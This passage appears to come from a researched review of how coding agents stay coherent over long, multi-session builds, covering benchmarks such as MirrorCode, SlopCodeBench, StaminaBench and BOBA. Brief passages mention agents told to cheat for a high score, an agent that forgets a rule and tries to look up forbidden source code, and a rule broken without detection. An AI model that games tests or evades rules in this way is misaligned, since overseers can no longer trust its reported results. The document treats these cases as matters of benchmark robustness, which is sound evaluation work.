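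The design drew harsher criticism. Gregory Terzian, a browser developer, wrote in the same Hacker News thread as wilsonzlin's reply that the rendering loop, which decides when the browser updates the page, ignored the web's specifications. Terzian called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The firm sells this kind of analysis, and its benchmark comes from ordinary commercial software, so the estimate may not apply to agents. It also found that the components are tightly connected, which matters for agents because a change in one place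 is more likely to break another.

Lin answered that Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections. He also reported that a later run split a badly broken version into self-contained packages and produced working code within days. By July he was writing that the original browser "fell far short of polished software".

embedding-shapes built a smaller browser with a single Codex agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had 20,000 lines of code, displayed pages successfully and used no outside Rust packages. It attempted less than Cursor's browser, and a person directed the agent throughout, but it still suggests that much of Cursor's code added little to what a user could see.

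### Successive sessions, simultaneous work and size

The compiler project had advantages largely unrelated to how its agents divided the work. Its agents could use GCC to check whether a file had been compiled correctly, whereas the browser's agents relied largely on written specifications, screenshots and the Rust compiler. The compiler's code was also much smaller. At roughly ten tokens per line, it would fill about one million-token context window, while the browser's code would fill at least ten.

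Neither maker ran a comparison that would separate the causes, such as having one agent build the same program over many sessions. The table therefore gives the most likely source of each failure.

| Failure | Project | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rewrote functions that already existed | Compiler | Successive sessions, perhaps also simultaneous work |
| New features broke old ones | Compiler | Successive sessions and size |
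| Agents overwrote one another's kernel fixes | Compiler | Simultaneous work |
| Agents waited for locks or misused them | Browser | Simultaneous work |
| Commits did not compile | Browser | Simultaneous work, which Cursor chose not to slow down |
| An agent added a second JavaScript engine | Browser | Simultaneous work |
| A single planner became overwhelmed | Browser | Size |
| The 16-bit code was too large | Compiler | The model's ability |

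The late regressions are the hardest to attribute to a cause. As a program grows, each change has to be consistent with more existing code, and a new session starts without having read any of it. An agent that never lost its context would have less to rediscover, but it would also struggle once the program no longer fit in its context window.

Most of the browser's documented failures came from running many agents at once, so they are poor evidence that a single agent would lose track of its work between sessions. The stopgaps could easily have led to that kind of problem, though. If nobody recorded that QuickJS was temporary, an agent in a later session would have no reason to remove it.

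### Later builds

In July 2026 Cursor tested an improved harness against the old one. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how agents using each harness built a version of SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents did not know existed.

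Cursor ran four combinations of models on each harness. After four hours the new harness scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every run on the new harness eventually reached 100%.

The gap was widest with xAI's Grok 4.5. The old harness accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours before Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old run also split the program into 54 packages, three of them separate attempts at handling SQL, the database's query language. The new run settled on nine packages early and kept them.

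This kind of duplication may not show up in test scores. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model from Cursor, as worker, both harnesses eventually passed every query, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908.

Several of the changes address lost decisions. Planners have to settle design questions themselves and make sure that no two parts of the project decide the same question. They record the answers in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent merges the documents, and the references show which code has to change. These measures would not have helped the mail program if the agent in session 1 had still forgotten to record code 7.

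Agents also maintain a short guide to unexpected behavior they encountered, and the harness loads the guide's index for every new agent. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no separate figures. Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The grading also covered only the answers to queries, so a database could pass and still lose data in a crash.

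The runs on the new harness cost between $1,339 and $10,565. Cursor also ran Fable 5 alone, at a cost of $20,057 according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, but it graded that run only informally. Cursor had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the harness it went into runaway spirals that the other models had not shown, and the team had no time to adjust the prompts.

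Single agents have also built low-level systems quickly. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how Claude Fable 5 built the core of a kernel modelled on Windows from scratch and got it to boot in an emulator. The kernel reportedly passed all of its self-tests, though that is a much weaker check than compiling Linux.

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, November 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had written a small operating system and the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. Carlini's agents had not got their assembler and linker working reliably. The new tools could also compile themselves, and the second and third generations were identical byte for byte. However, they have only 6,430 lines and handle a limited dialect of C that the agent designed around its own code.

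The agent did all this in one session, with three compactions and no other agents involved. It still made and fixed 113 defects in the system, 45 of which produced no error message. In one case, the code for writing an array and the code for reading it used the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out. The defect appeared only when a program read an array that Linux had written. The mail app's stand-in server had the same weakness.

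Monperrus found that only 59 of the 113 defects appear in a commit message. A later session that relied on the project's history would have no record of the other 54.

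## MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs

Carlini's agents could check their compiler against GCC, and Cursor's agents rebuilt SQLite from its manual. MirrorCode turns this kind of project into a standard test. The research group Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026 to measure how large a program one agent can rebuild alone, without seeing the original source code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, funded and helped develop it. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

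In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the low end is about 80 working hours.

### How a task works

Each target is a command-line program, which takes typed commands and prints text. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run with any input but cannot read. It must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way, in a programming language Epoch has chosen.

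One of the smaller targets is `cal`, which prints calendars. Many versions of `cal` leave 11 days out of September 1752, because Britain changed calendars that month. An agent that thinks to try that month can see exactly what its own program should print, but otherwise it may learn about the missing days only from a failed test, or not at all.

The harness gives the agent a command line, a text editor, a tool that can run the visible tests any number of times, and a tool for submitting the finished program. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code or download libraries that would do part of the work.

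Epoch AI then copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program, and runs hundreds or thousands of tests. The new program's output has to match the original's character for character, including its error messages. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The agent never sees some of the tests (34% on average), so a program that stored the answers to the visible ones would fail. Epoch also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none managed it with the current version of the harness.

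The 25 targets range from Unix utilities and compression tools to cryptography and interpreters (programs that run code written in another language). Epoch sorts them into small, medium and large. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of the April results, gives the sizes of some early targets, including `cal` at 984 lines and pkl, a configuration language from Apple, at 61,461.

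Line counts can overstate the size of a task, though. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) lists a target called qsv_select at 87,000 lines, but it only selects and reorders table columns. The count probably covers the whole qsv toolkit, most of which the agent doesn't have to rebuild.

Many coding benchmarks limit spending on each attempt to between $1 and $10. Epoch allowed far more, and one run on one of the largest targets lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch has since started a leaderboard for new models, with a different selection of tasks and different limits.

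| | June 2026 paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages the agent writes in | Six for small and medium targets | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large targets | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

The leaderboard would have cut off the 19-day run after a week.

### Results by model and size

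In June, Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 had 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The results are better if only the best run on each program counts. Epoch's paper, which Clark quotes, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The agents never reached 99% on the other four. One lucky run is enough to put a program among the 17, so the 56% is a better estimate of how the best of these models would do on a given attempt.

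Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers. Accounts of the largest programs differ. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, but the paper says that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl. Both may be right, because Epoch also calls the gotree result a success, even though the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests and so left the task unsolved under the strict rule. If pkl was a similar near miss, the largest program that an agent is known to have almost completely rebuilt had about 61,000 lines. The 19-day run may well have fallen short of a perfect score too.

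The strict rule gets harsher as the number of tests grows. Suppose a rebuilt program gives the right output for 99.9% of inputs, and that the tests are independent of one another. Its chance of passing all 2,001 tests is then

$$0.999^{2001} \approx 0.14$$

Real tests overlap a great deal, so this is only a rough illustration. Still, a low solve rate on large programs is weak evidence that agents lose control of them, because large programs tend to have more behaviour to test and one wrong detail is enough to fail the task. Agents that fail a task typically still pass 90% or more of its tests.

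Epoch estimates that the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Running Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as running Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since the June scores, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 56% is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. The leaderboard's scores can't be compared directly with that figure, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which are the easiest, and gives agents more tokens on medium ones. In September 2026, Epoch still described MirrorCode as not fully solved.

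### A near miss and a failure

gotree has more than 40 commands, for jobs such as converting, comparing and editing trees. The commands have to agree on how the program stores a tree in memory, so a mistake in that shared format would probably break many of them at once. The best rebuilt versions got everything right except one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. GPT-5.5 managed gotree as well, and both models did so in several programming languages, at a cost of $100 to $400. That makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke.

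Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it. The tool has hundreds of rules, and a rebuilt version has to report the same problems in the same words and at the same positions. The formatting rules also interact, since breaking one line in a different place can change how the next lines should be formatted. An agent could understand the overall design and still get many of these details wrong.

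The two other programs that gave agents particular trouble were giac_subset, which does algebra, and mailauth, which checks whether an email comes from its stated sender. The algebra may have been hard because $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ are equally correct, but only the form that the original program prints will pass. For mailauth, agents may have had to write some of the cryptography themselves because they couldn't download a library. These explanations are guesses based on what the programs do, but they suggest that detail and specialist knowledge can matter more than a program's size.

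The scores don't show why a particular run failed. An agent that gave up early and one that used its whole budget can both score 95%. For the four programs whose best run passed more than 99% of the tests, the most likely explanation is missed edge cases, as with gotree. Lost interfaces are less likely, because if an agent changes how two parts of a program exchange data and forgets to update one of them, many visible tests will usually fail. The agent can run those tests at any time and repair the damage, so the final score is a poor measure of how often agents contradicted their own earlier work. A benchmark that graded only the finished version of Monperrus's operating system would not have counted any of the defects that the agent fixed before then.

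### One long session

MirrorCode runs can exceed the context window. When they do, the harness compacts the context instead of resetting it, so MirrorCode doesn't directly test whether a new agent can take over work it didn't start.

A billion-token budget also covers much less than a billion tokens of new text. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* puts the cost of a billion-token run at about $550, or 55 cents per million tokens, a price so low that most of the tokens must be earlier text that the model rereads with each query. If the prompt averaged 500,000 tokens, a billion would cover only 2,000 queries. Still, a run that lasts 19 days almost certainly goes through many compactions.

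Compaction does less harm here than it would in most projects, because little of the necessary information exists only in the conversation. The original program, its documentation and the tests stay available. An agent that forgets how gotree handles a missing branch length can run it again to check. Clark considers this ability to learn about an unfamiliar program by probing it more important than the coding itself.

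In MirrorCode, the facts that an edit must agree with in Mohammadi and colleagues' formula are of two kinds. The agent can recover any fact about the program's outward behaviour by running the original, but it can recover facts about its own code, such as which function expects which arguments, only by rereading that code. The agent's remaining coherence problem is therefore staying consistent with its own design, and the tests expose most of the mistakes that affect the score.

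Compaction is less likely to lead an agent to break the rules in MirrorCode than in Salle and colleagues' similar task, because MirrorCode's sandbox enforces the most important ones. An agent that forgets it isn't allowed to look up the source code still can't do so, because it has no internet connection.

### Did the models remember the originals?

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen much of their code in training, which Epoch AI accepts could inflate the scores. Before testing, Epoch checked whether models could reproduce parts of a program's code word for word. Agents succeeded on several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that the models did show signs of having memorised. Epoch concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed, and expects the same abilities to carry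 over to code the models have never seen.

The successes support this argument better than the failures do, because the failures are harder to interpret. Models are most likely to memorise famous programs, which are often large and complicated, so memory could have helped a great deal on a program that the model still failed to finish.

A test for word-for-word recall can also miss vaguer memories, since a model that can't quote gotree's code may still know roughly how its authors divided it into parts. This matters for coherence because even a partly remembered design would give the agent a plan that compaction couldn't remove. Having agents write in a different language from the original prevents simple copying, but a design remembered from a Go program is just as useful when writing in Ada.

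Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to rebuild the program from its behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. The model has read the code and perhaps learned what it does, but the task gives it the behaviour and requires the code. Vetto has an interest in the argument because it sells improved benchmark tasks of this type, but the comparison is reasonable. The comparison makes it less likely that agents simply recited gotree, though a remembered design could still have helped them.

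Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private. This stops developers from training future models on those tasks, but it can't undo any exposure to the programs themselves.

### What a fixed target leaves out

The near-complete rebuild of pkl is the best evidence in MirrorCode that an agent can keep a large design consistent. Pkl is a programming language, and the parts that read the code, work out what it means and run it all depend on one another, so an agent can't finish them separately and expect them to match. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that the targets are mostly collections of simple, standard functions with little architecture, which an agent can build one small piece at a time. That is a fair description of some targets, and perhaps of parts of gotree, but it fits pkl much less well.

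ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is a similar benchmark with even larger programs, including FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Agents have to rebuild 200 programs, each from a runnable copy and its documentation, but they get only six hours and a thousand steps per program, so failure on a large one could simply mean that the agent ran out of time. MirrorCode's budgets make it the better test of whether size itself is the obstacle, and its results suggest that it often isn't, at least up to tens of thousands of lines. According to Vetto, four leading agents on ProgramBench spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program, which shows how much they rely on it.

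Few software projects have an original program to probe. Suppose the mail program's server were a MirrorCode target. The agent would not have to choose a code for "delete", because the original server already uses 7 and would delete a message whenever the agent sent that code. If the agent later forgot what 7 meant, it could send it again. Rebuilding an existing program removes most of the decisions that would otherwise exist only in the agent's own code.

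An agent could still break the logging rule without being caught. MirrorCode compares only what a program prints, so if the rebuilt server's bulk import didn't write to the log, the server would pass unless a test restored a mailbox from the log and printed the result.

Agents do worse on work that has no exact answer to check against. Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks differ from MirrorCode's in many ways, so the lack of an exact answer may only partly explain the worse results.

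MirrorCode also doesn't score code quality. It would have given full marks to both the bloated SQLite rebuild from Cursor's old harness and the compact one from the new harness. The extra lines become a problem when the program has to change, because a later agent must find every copy of the code that needs changing. In MirrorCode the target never changes and the work ends when the agent submits it, so a messy design can only hurt the agent before then. SlopCodeBench and StaminaBench instead make agents extend code they have already written.

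## SlopCodeBench and StaminaBench: agents extending their own code

Software users keep asking for changes, and each change has to fit code whose author didn't anticipate it. SlopCodeBench and StaminaBench imitate this by revealing one request at a time. SlopCodeBench starts a new session for each request, while StaminaBench uses one session throughout.

### One checkpoint at a time

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has 36 problems, each split into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for 196 in all. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a program. At each later one, it gets the folder as it left it and a description of the next feature. The harness deletes everything else, including the earlier conversation. The standard prompt doesn't ask for notes, so the agent has to learn about its earlier work mainly from the code.

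The descriptions cover only what a user can observe, such as commands and their output. The agent never sees the tests, and it decides how to organise the code. It then has to build on its own design decisions, whereas in benchmarks that replay the history of an existing project, human developers have already made most of the important ones.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated score, which leaves out the earlier tests so that one old mistake doesn't cause every later checkpoint to fail. Their core score covers only behaviour stated or shown in the description.

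GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule and 28.1% in isolation. No model completed a whole problem without a mistake. The difficulty of extending old code explains only part of these low scores. The hidden tests include unusual cases that the descriptions leave the agent to work out, and agents passed the core tests only 64.6% of the time at the first checkpoint, where there is no old code.

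### Measuring decay

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. "Erosion" is the concentration of a program's logic in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every `if` and loop. Each function $f$ gets a mass that also takes its length in lines into account:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

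Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67, close to the agents' average of 0.68.

"Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as copying a list without changing it.

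| Average across models | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Core pass rate | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Pass rate on error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Pass rate on other hidden functional tests | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Functions with a complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

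In one of the clearest cases, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge grew from 38 lines to 240 over the eight checkpoints. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the last, the agent had replaced that tool with a handwritten loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for `--name value` and one for `--name=value`, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

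Human code also decays, but less. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents with only the best programmers. Orlanski and colleagues also found that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code, but that comparison is weaker because they measured agents per checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, and people per commit, which may fix one line.

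### A search tool that outgrows its design

Another SlopCodeBench problem, code_search, shows how an early choice can make a later request fail. The agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The checkpoints are real, but the agent's choices below are hypothetical.

1. The first checkpoint asks for a search of Python files by exact text or by regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. The agent treats every file as plain text, which is all the request needs.
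2. The second adds JavaScript and C++. Plain text works for any language, so the design looks like a good one.
3. The third asks for patterns with placeholders. The pattern `save($X)` should find every call to `save` and report what is inside the brackets. A new session sees that everything so far uses regular expressions and turns the pattern into one that reads up to the next closing bracket. On `save(a)` it correctly reports `a`. On `save(load(a))` it stops too early and reports `load(a`.
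4. The fourth asks for automatic fixes. A user wants to change `save($X)` to `save($X, now)`. The tool should turn `save(load(a))` into `save(load(a), now)`, but it produces `save(load(a, now))`, which passes the extra value to the wrong function.

To handle nested brackets reliably, the tool has to parse the code, or work out its grammatical structure. An agent that realises this at the third checkpoint can rebuild the search around a parser or add a parser as another branch beside the text search. In one real run, a single function had separate branches for each kind of rule and had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint.

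This can happen without any loss of information between sessions. The first agent had no information about placeholders, and the third had access to all the old code. In Mohammadi and colleagues' terms, the coherence debt could be zero at every step. The original design didn't suit the later requirements, a problem human programmers also run into.

### A hundred rounds of changes

In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026), agents build a web server that lets other programs create, read, change and delete stored records. The benchmark generates change requests automatically, so a sequence can run for as long as someone is willing to pay for it. The researchers used 100 rounds of changes after the initial build.

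The benchmark starts from a formal description of two or three types of record, such as coffee batches and subscriptions. In each turn, it draws about five changes from a fixed list, such as adding a field, renaming a record type or changing the rules for when an order may be submitted. Either a random sampler or a language model picks the changes, and a program rejects those that conflict. The benchmark then updates the description, derives new tests from it, and sends the agent the changes in plain English. By the later turns, the best servers have about 6,000 lines.

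A run ends at the first turn in which any test fails and the agent cannot repair the fault within its allowed retries. With no retries, the best result was an average of 6.2 turns, by GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This sounds worse than it is. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of getting each turn right, it will last on average

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

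turns when the sequence is long. An average of 6.2 therefore corresponds to getting about 86% of turns completely right.

Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the context grows. Several of their examples don't fit that explanation, because the failures came almost immediately. In the initial build, Kimi K2.5 accepted empty values that the instructions told it to reject. In another run, on the turn after the initial build, it had to rename the record type `Subscription` to `MealPlan` without changing its fields, but it also renamed the field `subscription_tier` to `mealplan_tier`. Declining attention may well matter more in long runs, but most runs without retries didn't get that far.

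### How much feedback helps

Two retries with detailed error messages let agents last many more turns. In the same harness, OpenCode, GLM-5 went from 4.5 turns to 57. Most of the gain depended on the detail in the messages. When the messages indicated only that something had failed, GLM-5 lasted 10.7 turns, and another model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 39.4 turns to 2.8. Stronger models kept improving up to about five attempts per turn and then levelled off.

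The figure of 57 turns is optimistic for unattended work because the messages come from the same tests that decide the score, and they often state both what the server returned and what it should have returned. Few real projects have such complete tests for a feature that was just requested. The harness also mattered a lot, since GLM-5 reached only 15.1 turns in Mini-SWE with the same number of retries.

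All seven models were open-weight. Sobal and colleagues left out the leading closed models because of the expense, estimating that running GPT-5.5 in a single harness would cost about $22,700. StaminaBench therefore gives better evidence about the value of feedback than about how long the best current agents would last.

### Isolated and continuous work

Two other benchmarks often appear alongside these, but only SWE-Milestone makes agents build on their own work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, has 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. Models scored over 80% when each goal started from the human developers' code, but at most 38%, with Claude Opus 4.6, when they had to carry their own code forward. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the release notes for a new version of a program and has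 it make all the changes in one go. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the 48 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 23%, compared with 73% on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are single bug fixes. No SWE-EVO task builds on an earlier one, so that gap reflects the size of the change.

The drop in SWE-Milestone could occur because agents write code that is hard to extend or because they leave mistakes in it. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta separated these causes in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using much newer models. They took chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and started a new conversation for each request. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agents never learned the results.

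They then gave agents the same later request, starting from either the developers' code or the agent's own. When the agent's earlier work had passed every hidden test, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers'. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own, and the average drop across 11 models was about one percentage point. When the agent's earlier work contained a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than on the developers' code.

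On these projects, undetected mistakes did far more damage than poor structure. This may not fully apply to SlopCodeBench, because these agents were adding to projects that people had designed, and 20 requests may be too few for poor structure to become a serious obstacle.

### Is decay a sign of lost knowledge?

Erosion can rise even when agents are keeping track of the project. If an agent in one session adds an eighth option to forge by copying the branches for the seventh, it has understood the existing code quite well. The copying is poor style, but it doesn't make any two parts of the program contradict each other.

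Duplication makes a later contradiction more likely. If a user asks forge to reject empty values, an agent has to find and change 14 branches, and missing one would leave the program inconsistent. Decay may therefore be a cause of incoherence rather than a symptom of it, but SlopCodeBench offers little evidence of this effect. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was practically zero (−0.018). The program's length was a better predictor, though still a weak one (−0.212). Erosion was associated with slightly higher costs.

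An experiment with prompts supports this. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code was not enough to prevent failures over a few checkpoints. This doesn't show that tidy code is useless, because the prompt may have distracted the model from getting the details right.

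Regressions are closer to the incoherence in the mail program, because a later session has broken something that an earlier one established. Cuadron and Gupta found regressions in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, and the broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour unrelated to the new request. A language model assigned those causes and no person checked them, so the ranking is only indicative.

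Deng and colleagues let agents keep their context, with compaction, from one goal to the next. The agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but broken old behaviour still accumulated, so even regressions don't prove that the break between sessions is to blame. An agent can remember writing a function and still fail to notice that a change elsewhere breaks it. Nobody has run the same chain of requests both in one long session and in separate ones, which would show how much starting fresh harms agents' performance.

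Simple arithmetic also explains much of the failure over long sequences. Cuadron and Gupta report a failure rate of 3% to 6% per request that does not fall as a chain goes on. At the low end, the chance of 20 clean requests in a row is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Claude Opus 5.5 completed 55.8% of chains without a missed request or regression. A small, steady error rate could produce that figure even if the agent's understanding of the project did not gradually decline.

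The agents most lacked a way to tell that something had gone wrong. Telling them only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair, raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without that message did not help. The models could not reliably detect failures themselves, and were right only 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of work was correct. This is a reason for caution about harnesses that rely on a second agent to review code, although Anthropic's evaluator had the advantage of clicking through a running app.

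### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

Benchmarks of eight or 20 steps could miss damage that takes months to appear. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (September 2026) describes a trial at HumanLayer, a developer-tools company run by Dex Horthy. For three or four months, the company let agents develop software with light supervision. It left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover.

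The code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, including what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine" in which four processes exchanged messages through several channels. HumanLayer eventually abandoned all of it.

Size alone can't explain this, because Carlini's compiler was about three times as large and kept a coherent architecture. The compiler's agents could check their work against GCC and follow a familiar textbook design, while HumanLayer's agents probably had neither. Horthy attributes the problem to agents imitating the code they find, so that each bad pattern makes the next one more likely. If he is right, the trouble came partly from later sessions copying earlier ones too closely, and better notes about past decisions could have made it worse.

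The account is weak evidence. It omits the names of the models and the number of faults users saw, and leaving bad code in place on purpose made failure more likely. Horthy also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since HumanLayer sells a platform on which engineers use coding agents while keeping control of the architecture, and the article promotes his conference talk. He does accept that agents have become very good at well-defined tasks.

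Horthy also ran six SlopCodeBench problems, which have 30 checkpoints in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each solved ten, or 33%. He cautions that the sample is too small to be conclusive, and the figure isn't comparable with scores on all 196 checkpoints.

### Are newer models decaying less?

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund SlopCodeBench, publishes results for newer models on the full benchmark. The table combines these results with scores Snorkel AI listed around June 2026 and with Cuadron and Gupta's regression rates.

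| Model | SlopCodeBench checkpoints solved | Erosion | BOBA chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 0.49 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 0.66 | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No score listed | No score listed | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 0.70 | 22.9% |

Newer models show no clear improvement in erosion. GPT-6 Astra's code was more eroded than GPT-5.5's, and Opus 5.5's was only slightly better than Opus 4.6's. Thinking effort seems to matter as much as model generation, since GPT-6 Astra's erosion rose to 0.70 at medium effort. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they can't show whether code now decays more slowly from one checkpoint to the next. Snorkel AI also appears to have changed how it counts wasteful patterns, which rules out a fair comparison of verbosity.

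The strict score has barely improved either. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by four checkpoints out of 196. On core tests alone, Opus 5.5 reached 74%, compared with 65% for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, so newer models meet more of the requirements stated plainly in the descriptions but still miss unusual cases.

Regressions are becoming less common. The share of chains in which a later request broke earlier work fell by nearly half between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. OpenAI's models improved more slowly. Cuadron and Gupta did not test the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In a third of its attempts, Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, produced a finished program that failed at least one test.

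## Hundreds of supervised sessions on one codebase

HumanLayer's engineers mostly left their agents alone. In the projects below, one person set the agents' tasks and judged the results over days, weeks or months, and so could correct many of their mistakes.

### One role, two names

A developer who spent three months building a business platform with a coding agent found that the agent did not keep names consistent across sessions. In session 47, it called the two kinds of user "employee" and "manager". In session 112, it added a feature and called them "staff" and "leader". Each session produced correct code, but the program now had two sets of names for the same roles across more than 30 files. The developer also found one enum value (an entry in a fixed list of allowed values, such as statuses) written in four ways.

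The account doesn't go through the code, but an example shows how both sessions could have been right. Suppose the agent in session 47 stores each user's role as text and lets a user approve holidays if the role is `"manager"`. Its test creates a manager and passes. In session 112 the agent adds a team report that only a `"leader"` may open. Its test creates a leader and also passes. But no real user has the role `"leader"`, so nobody can open the report. The program doesn't crash, because comparing two different words is valid and returns `false`.

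Using four names for the same status can cause errors that are harder to notice. If finished orders are split equally among `completed`, `complete`, `COMPLETED` and `done`, a report that counts only `completed` will show a quarter of the true total, and that figure may look believable.

The mismatches that the developer describes in more detail surfaced slowly. One module looked up items by an identifier ending in `_exam`, while the storage code, written in a different session, used the same identifier without the ending. The fault took days to appear. A query used the column `content_id` where it needed `related_content_id`. It found no rows, so the dashboard showed 0% efficiency for every user, and nobody questioned it for weeks. The agent had never inspected the database's structure, so it could have made this second mistake in a single session.

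The role names were already in the code, unlike the approved login module in Muku's experiment, and an agent that searched for existing roles would have found them. This one person's report doesn't identify the agent or the model, or give the number of sessions that reused the right names, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current model would make the same mistake.

The developer now keeps roles, statuses and similar values in central files of constants and points the agent to them at the start of every session. That supplies the missing fact, but the agent can still type `"leader"` by hand. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, one line can prevent that:

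```ts
export type Role = "employee" | "manager";
```

If all the code uses this type for roles, a comparison with `"leader"` no longer compiles. The compiler doesn't check role values inside database queries written as text, so the database would need its own rule to reject unknown values.

### Three layers of written context

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, February 2026) describes a much larger written record. Vasilopoulos, whose background is in chemistry, directed Claude Code through 283 sessions over 70 days of part-time work and produced a real-time multiplayer simulation with 108,256 lines of C#. The paper doesn't name the models, which were much older than today's.

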